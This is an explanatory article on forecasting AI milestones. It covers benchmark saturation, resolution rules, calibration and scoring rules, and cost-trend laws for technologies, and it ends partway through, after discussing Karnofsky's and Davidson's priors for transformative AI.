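# Forecasting when AI will reach benchmarks: trend extrapolation, expert judgement and the burden of proof

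## What a milestone forecast is and how it is scored

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability, or what level they will reach by a given date. Some forecasters extrapolate trends by fitting a curve to past data, such as test scores or the computing power used in training, and extending it. Others rely on the judgement of people who know the field, collected through surveys, tournaments and prediction markets. The forecasts that attract the most interest concern unprecedented events, such as machines outperforming people at every task, for which forecasters have no track record. Researchers therefore also study nearer milestones, many of them benchmark scores, whose outcomes are known within months or a few years.

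### Benchmarks, human level and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached on it by a given date. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Human experts score roughly 90%. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction.

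A system "reaches" a benchmark when its score crosses a chosen threshold, which may be a round number or the score of a group of people. For example, computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. A benchmark is saturated, by contrast, when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must approach the highest level the test seems to permit. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. Reaching human level does not imply saturation, because systems that all match people can still differ from one another.

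Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top systems are indistinguishable. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the two scores are 90% and 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, which the formula treats as 100. The standard error is then 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45, and the index is 0.82, which falls in the band for high saturation. If the formula counted all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the index would be practically zero.

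By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated. The count depends heavily on using the square root of the test size. With the full test size instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although their ranking changes little. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can be high on a test where every system does badly.

A rising score curve has to flatten as it nears the test's ceiling, whatever is happening to the underlying ability. The ceiling may be below 100% if the answer key contains errors. A record score can also stop rising because nobody runs the test any more. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and warns that developers may drop a test because of cost or positioning as well as saturation.

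### Resolution rules

Every forecast question needs rules for deciding the answer, known as resolution criteria, and these can shift the result by many points. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the turn of 2025, where several benchmarks would stand at the end of that year. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The organisers did not count the score because it was the best of five attempts, and a working engineer cannot usually consult the hidden tests to see which attempt passed. Under their rule, the record that December was 62%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later review of the same survey, gives the record after the announcement as 71.7%. Two forecasters who disagreed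 only about which scores count could therefore start almost ten points apart.

Whether a score counts can also depend on how much the system spent. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The rules on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction-market version of one survey question, allowed software tools but barred any system whose computing cost more than paying a human to do the same work. They also allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify scores inflated by contamination, the leaking of test material into a system's training data. OpenAI had announced a score of 25% for o3 without publishing the cost, so the organisers compared guesses at o3's costs with guesses at human wages and put the countable score at 16%. They later revised it to 24%, after concluding that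 they had probably mistaken a total cost for a cost per problem. The dispute over whether systems could use a calculator on MATH, a test of competition problems, was also about the conditions under which a score should count.

The reported score can also depend on who measured it. The survey told respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, was 35%; the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Developers' own figures may instead be too high, since outside evaluators often get substantially lower ones, as Sarma and colleagues note. The test itself may also change. Binksmith and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the Cybench question to the 40 tasks of August 2024. They could not do the same when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, and the question about it ended without an answer.

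### Two forms of question

A forecaster can predict either the score AI will reach by a given date or the date when it will reach a given score. The FrontierMath question is of the first kind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, included a question of the second kind, about the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Forecasting the record score on a given date is closely connected to forecasting when a given score will be reached. The record can only rise, so the probability that it will be at least 70% on 31 December is also the probability that some system will reach 70% by that day. But errors look very different in the two forms. An error of 10 points amounts to six months if scores climb by 20 points a year, but five years if they climb by 2. Dates also have no upper limit, and a good date forecast has to allow for the score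 never being reached. A question about the score on a set date can always be resolved on that date, which makes it much easier to build up a record of hits and misses.

In either form a serious answer is a distribution, a spread of probability over the possible outcomes. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a question about the benchmark's hardest tier at the end of 2026, at one point showed these odds:

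| Best score | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 3% | 4% |
| 40–50% | 8% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% | 27% |
| 60–70% | 30% | 57% |
| 70–80% | 27% | 84% |
| 80–90% | 12% | 96% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 100% |

A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The running total passes 50% about three-quarters of the way through the 60–70% row, so the median, or 50th percentile, is about 68%. The 10th percentile is about 47% and the 90th about 85%. The table can also be read as a forecast about dates, since the market put a 43% chance on some system reaching 70% before the year's end.

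A group forecast also needs a rule for combining individual answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a simple one for the 2025 survey, which was to take the median of all the respondents' medians. This limits the effect of extreme answers but discards each respondent's stated uncertainty.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. About one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should occur, and about half of all results should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts. For example, 15 forecasters on the public forecasting platform Metaculus once had a combined median of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%, on the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).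 The result was 40.7%. That was a poor forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see results below their 25th percentile about a quarter of the time.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. Someone who knows that 30% of a certain type of question ends in "yes" can answer 30% every time and be calibrated without identifying which ones. To score well under a scoring rule, a forecaster must both be calibrated and distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score, or log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules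 for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

The Olympiad question shows how far the two can diverge. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Rounding these to 2% and 10%, and adding a 50% forecast for comparison, gives the following.

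| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

When the event happens, the 2% forecast's Brier score is about a fifth higher (worse) than the 10% forecast's, and its log loss is 70% higher. The two scoring rules differ more as forecasts approach zero. A forecast of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.998, only slightly worse than the 2% forecast's, but a log loss of 6.91, and a forecast of zero has an infinite log loss. Counting right and wrong calls would not distinguish between these forecasts, since all of them are below 50%.

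Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 10%, stating 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. Stating 2% gives a worse score of 0.1 × 0.9604 + 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.096. In general, if the believed chance is q and the stated one is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q.

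Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If 11 of 200 questions end in "yes", a forecaster who always answered 2% has a better Brier score than one who always answered 10% (0.053 against 0.054, where lower is better) but a worse log score (0.234 against 0.226). Choosing a rule therefore means judging how bad it is to have given a very low probability to something that then happens. Readers also need to know which scale a Brier score uses. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) keeps it, but a version that halves the score is now common.

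The continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score, applies to forecasts of a number, such as a benchmark score. It compares the whole forecast distribution with the result. If the forecast is a single value, the continuous ranked probability score is the distance between that value and the result.

### Two simple standards

A score means little by itself, because some questions are easy, so forecasters need a baseline to compare it with. Two baselines that require no knowledge of AI are the no-change forecast, in which a quantity stays at its latest value, and the continued trend, in which it keeps changing as it has been.

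The best score on OSWorld rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. The forecast for the end of 2025 depends on how that trend is extended. Assuming no change gives 24.5%, and adding the same number of points each month gives 43%. Doubling every eight months gives 69%, but would pass 100% only a few months later. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of successes to failures grows at a steady rate, stays below 100% and gives 54%. The actual score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI, which had first published a lower figure. Because the same two scores support several forecasts, someone who picks the curve after seeing the result can make extrapolation look better than it was. More elaborate mathematics may not help much. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (2005) concluded from 25 years of research that sophisticated techniques had added negligible accuracy, and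 recommended simple methods and combinations of forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either of the simple standards on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament with known answers. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly, so the result is a weaker guide to benchmarks that change quickly.

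Expert judgement ought to add information that past values do not contain. An expert may know that a stronger model is close to release, that developers are training for a particular test, or that a tenth of its questions are faulty. In the 2025 survey, however, the median respondent expected 62% on Cybench and the result was 82%. After reading respondents' explanations, Epoch AI attributed the miss partly to respondents who stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating the existing trend, and partly to a theory that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. The theory was plausible as inside knowledge, but it made the forecasts worse. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, some respondents predicted scores above the estimated maximum.

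### Burden of proof as prior odds

People often say that a surprising forecast bears the burden of proof; Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder, has examined that demand in the case of transformative AI. Probability theory gives it an exact form. Here the burden of proof is the strength of evidence needed to move a starting probability, called the prior, to the probability claimed. Bayes' rule, written in odds, reads:

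new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Moving from 4% to 50% therefore takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving from 4% to 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, requires that ratio to be 216.

Evidence can fit a claim and still leave its probability far below 50%. Suppose test scores have doubled in a year, and that such a rise had a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 45% chance if it is false. The ratio is 2, which raises the claim's probability from 4% to just under 8%. Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two pieces with a ratio of 5 each would raise it from 4% to just over 50%. The opinions of two experts who have looked at the same chart are not independent, so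 their ratios cannot simply be multiplied.

The prior usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the present one. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were already saturated, which suggests a prior near 43% for the claim that a new benchmark will be saturated within two years. But some of those benchmarks were only about a month old, and most were popular enough for several developers to report results on them. Benchmarks written by experts also showed less saturation at comparable ages, so a forecaster who chose that narrower class would start with a lower prior. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class is right, and the choice can affect the forecast more than the evidence does. Evidence that is six times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises a prior of 4% to 20%, and a prior of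 20% to 60%.

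## Technology costs: experts against simple formulas

Technology costs are the fullest reference class for the claim that a trend will continue. Records of the cost of a transistor, a tonne of polystyrene or a watt of solar panel go back decades. Researchers have used them to test simple formulas against later costs and, for energy, against expert forecasts.

### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

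cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at)

If a is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in seven years. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here B is a constant, and cumulative production is the total number of units made so far. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if w is 0.32.

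Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws and four other formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed. Their 62 technologies ranged from chemicals and computer hardware to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past costs well, but its extra parameter had been fitted to noise, and it forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

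Sahal had earlier suggested that the two laws should be hard to tell apart if cumulative production grows exponentially, because a constant percentage saving per doubling is then also a constant percentage saving per year. For example, if production to date doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology in their data. If production slowed, Wright's law would predict a slower fall in cost than Moore's law. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so anyone using it to predict when a technology will reach a given cost must also forecast production.

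A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. When both laws predict the same cost, their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond what one of them provides.

### How the errors grow

A forecast of this kind is much more useful if it comes with an honest estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

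log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

This differs from fitting a straight line to the logarithms, where the cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the cost continues from wherever the bad year left it, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead.

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average, and t the number of years ahead. The shocks of the next t years add tK² to the expected squared error. The estimated average is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds t²K²/m. Together:

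expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m is 5. The bracket is then 3 + 9/5 = 4.8 for a forecast three years ahead and 12 + 144/5 = 40.8 for one twelve years ahead. The second is 8.5 times the first. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so it is about 2.9 times as large at twelve years as at three. If the forecaster knew the true average change, the error would only double.

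The table applies the formula to the costs of a technology whose yearly shocks are around 10% (K = 0.1). A factor of 1.89 means that the actual cost would typically be either 1.89 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 1.89.

| Years ahead | Typical miss with 6 years of data | Typical miss with 17 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

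Extra data barely improve a forecast of next year's cost, because next year's shock is unpredictable. They help a good deal with forecasts twenty years ahead, where most of the error comes from misestimating the slope of the trend.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so shocks cancelled out more slowly than independent ones would. To account for this, they added a correlation between successive shocks and set its strength to match the observed errors. Because of that fitting, the overall size of the errors is a poor test of the revised formula. The pattern across the twenty horizons is a better test, since a single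 adjustment could easily have failed to fit them all.

The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and kept the 53 whose complete history showed a statistically significant improvement. They dropped nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, among others. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would pass that test in later decades. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue only among technologies that turned out to improve. Even among these, there were signs that progress beyond eleven years was slightly slower than forecast.

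That group is small. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture has been used commercially in oil extraction for 50 years without getting cheaper, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about it. The error rates of the 53 are therefore a poor starting point for forecasting a new technology with no cost record.

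### Experts and formulas on energy costs

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for a central estimate and a range. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts with those of models that used either Wright's or Moore's law. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, against actual costs in 2019. No forecast covered more than ten years.

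The models' forecasts were better than the experts' in both their ranges and their medians. The models' ranges covered the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a calibrated range should contain the actual cost nine times in ten. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre linked to the study, the four models' ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Experts were overconfident as well as wrong about the level of costs, and their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

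For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were above the actual 2019 cost, so costs had fallen faster than either the experts or the past trend suggested. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If they are right, the five misses are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones. The models' better performance is similarly limited as evidence, because it rests on a few related technologies and a single end date. The researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

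Energy experts sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Nuclear costs were rising, so extending the trend would at least have given the right direction there too.

Way and colleagues give a more striking example, although it comes from elaborate models and not interviews with experts. Nine teams modelling the economy, energy and climate made 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. An annual fall of 2.6% leaves 77% of the original cost after ten years, while one of 15% leaves 20%.

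Many of these models already included Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on how fast solar power could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could not fall. They did this partly to prevent implausibly fast deployment in the models. Actual costs later fell below one floor after another. Each limit may have seemed reasonable, but they all raised the projected costs. The teams presented these numbers as scenarios, not predictions. A plain Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost.

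Way and colleagues also tested a version of Wright's law with error ranges by using earlier data to forecast costs that were already known. For solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, because the data were few and volatile, though the ranges were wide enough to reflect this. The tests used the actual amount of each technology later installed, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

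Electrolysers also show how much choice a simple formula can leave to forecasters. *The structure of technological learning* compares several defensible ways of applying Wright's law to them, which differ, for instance, in whether experience with one type of electrolyser makes the others cheaper. The projections differ materially even when they assume the same cost reduction per doubling of experience. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues similarly warn that overfitting, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions have led technology forecasters to unreliable conclusions. Much of the formulas' good record comes from researchers fixing the rule before applying it to dozens of technologies.

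*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a later test, from 2024, in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to judge how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, rather than to estimate costs. The researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for past technologies of that type. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Overlap is a lenient standard, since a wide enough range overlaps with almost anything, and three technologies are not many. Still, the division of labour makes sense, because choosing the reference class requires knowledge of the technology, while the rate of cost decline can be taken from historical data.

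### Counts of past technology forecasts

Many technology forecasts predict events, such as the arrival of a new device, rather than numbers such as costs. These are closer in form to predictions that AI will pass a certain test. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine features of such forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons.

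However, the events that experts predicted came true most often. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Another possible explanation is that experts pick safer events to predict. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so the bias that Meng and colleagues found in energy does not seem to be general. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the reason is unclear from the data.

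Experts can also do badly at predicting events. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of 80%, about 80 should have come true.

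Counts like these depend on judges, who must decide what a loosely worded forecast meant and whether it came true. Their task is easier when the forecast has a deadline. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) could assess forecasts from the 1990s about unmanned systems, guns and missiles because the forecasters had stated what would appear by 2020.

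### From prices to test scores

The record on costs supports starting from a trend and distrusting narrow ranges around an expert's estimate. It gives weaker support to any particular curve for benchmark scores. Farmer and Lafond tested only unit costs, and their exploratory work suggested that even production, a closely related quantity, departs from exponential growth more readily. Performance measures may also behave differently. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a study of passenger aircraft in which a Lotka–Volterra model, first used for competing species, predicted performance better than Moore's law.

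Scores also have a ceiling, whereas a cost can keep halving. Forecasters often handle ceilings with S-shaped curves, but Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods place the top of the curve too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. Benchmark forecasters can avoid some of this bias because they know that the maximum score is 100% or slightly less. They would still face it if they tried to infer from early scores where AI progress will level off.

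The short life of benchmarks is a harder problem. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which leaves a forecaster with at most two yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond's error formula requires at least four when the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same data, as is always the case in practice. Monthly scores would supply more data points, but they wouldn't fit the formula's assumptions, because a record score stays flat between model releases, then jumps, and never falls.

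Forecasters should also expect larger errors when progress is fast. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were more erratic. A technology's yearly shocks were roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times its yearly improvement, both in logarithms. A technology improving at 0.1 a year would have shocks of about 0.10, and one improving at 0.5 a year, as transistors did, would have shocks of about 0.40. With six years of data, a one-year forecast at the faster rate is about as uncertain as an eight-year forecast at the slower rate.

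Benchmarks are also subject to selection effects. Designers choose tasks that current systems fail but that they consider worth measuring, and developers keep reporting scores mainly for tests on which their systems improve. Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies after it was known which had succeeded, and a collection of benchmarks with long, smooth upward curves would have the same flaw. Forecasters could avoid it by listing benchmarks when they are released and including those that later stall or disappear.

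Progress is hard to measure in both fields. A television set in 2020 was a much better product than one in 1960, and Farmer and Lafond accept that such changes in quality distort some of their data, though not for units like the kilowatt-hour, which stay the same. A benchmark's tasks are also fixed, but going from 85% to 95% may require a much larger gain in ability than going from 40% to 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

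The difference between Moore's and Wright's laws also matters for forecasting AI. Most curves of AI progress plot it against time, as Moore's law does, and cover years in which spending on computing and research grew quickly. If scores depend on that effort as costs depend on production under Wright's law, progress will slow when spending slows, and forecasters could not predict the slowdown from past scores.

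## Arguing from economic growth and research effort

Forecasters can extend past trends in costs and benchmark scores. They have no such trend for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because nobody has built it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, considered how good a forecast of transformative AI must be before people should take it seriously. He had in mind AI that would automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated the probability of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

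A common first reaction, which he initially shared, is that such a claim is too wild to accept without very strong arguments. He suggests that this feeling usually comes from some simple view of the matter, which serves as a prior and makes the claim look improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to consider the millions of startups that achieved little. For transformative AI, he considered priors based on the number of centuries in human history, the years of failed research, the steadiness of economic growth and the record of past hype.

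### One century among many

Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and gives that a 15–30% chance. The upper figure is roughly his two-thirds chance of transformative AI multiplied by an even chance that humans then cease to be the main force in world events. Multiplying again by an even chance that humans' successors can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation gives roughly the lower figure.

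Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior probability that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that probability is below 1 in 10 million.

He replies that centuries differ, since for most of human existence there were few people and hardly any technological progress. If people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. By Bayes' rule, raising that chance to 15% still requires evidence 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old.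 He doesn't estimate how much either fact should count, so whether together they provide a factor of 176 is a matter of judgement.

This burden of proof also applies to the claim that this is the most important century, which is a stronger claim than the AI forecast. Transformative AI could arrive by 2100 and something in a later century could still matter more, so a low prior for "most important century" does not directly limit the probability of transformative AI.

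### Sixty-four years without success

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much that failure should affect forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had lived in isolation since 1956 and received only an annual note on how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI.

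A traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, that gives 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for 2021 through 2036. However, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which nobody should have believed.

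Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, p:

chance in the next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

His central choice was p = 1/300. This is like starting with a record of 300 imaginary years, only one of them successful. After 64 real failures the record is one success in 364 years, so the chance of failure in 2021 is 363/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is:

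363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%.

The failures have little effect on this result, since they lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The result is low mainly because p was low to begin with. A value of 1/300 implies an even chance that AGI would take more than 299 years, so 64 years without it is not very surprising. To justify a figure far below 4%, someone would have to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

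Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. A second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same forecast as before. AI was growing faster, by about 11% a year if the number of published papers is a fair guide. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as in a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as 159 and the 16 years ahead as 40, so the chance by 2036 becomes 40/498, or 8%.

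A third version counts 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. This gives 13–15%, because Davidson expected computing to keep getting cheaper and developers to spend much more on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he assumed the largest run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Averaging the three versions gives his central estimate of 8% by 2036, within a range of 1–18%.

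The table compares his estimates with Karnofsky's. The last two columns show how many times more likely the remaining evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false.

| By | Davidson's prior (range) | Karnofsky's forecast | Ratio needed from central prior | Ratio needed from lowest prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 | 11 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 | 32 |
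| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 | 38 |

Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. That is right for the central prior, but a reader who prefers the low-end prior needs about five times as much evidence for the two later dates.

### How far the inputs can move the prior

Davidson estimated p from four reference classes and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The class he thought most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, which would suggest a p much higher than 1/300, but they leave out the fields that failed. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about 1 in 170 of the open ones solved each year, but they resemble AGI least. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

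The start date is also open to argument, because people were trying to automate their work long before 1956. These are the probabilities of AGI by 2036 for different choices, counting calendar years:

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

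A start in 5000 BC favours the sceptic because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s, when technology was advancing much faster. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With p at 1/300, the probability by 2036 rose back to about 3%. Once the years are weighted this way, the choice of p matters more than the start date.

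A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI research is not clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Research is indeed not a series of independent trials, but Davidson uses them for convenience. If he fixes the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its annual chances of success were much lower at first, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

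A more serious limitation is that the method ignores what AI systems can do. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year formula will give a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the following ten years, whether the best systems are close to AGI or nowhere near it. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because systems then were far less capable than AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make the figures too low. He offered his figures as a starting point to combine with evidence about what AI systems can do.

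### The trends behind biological anchors

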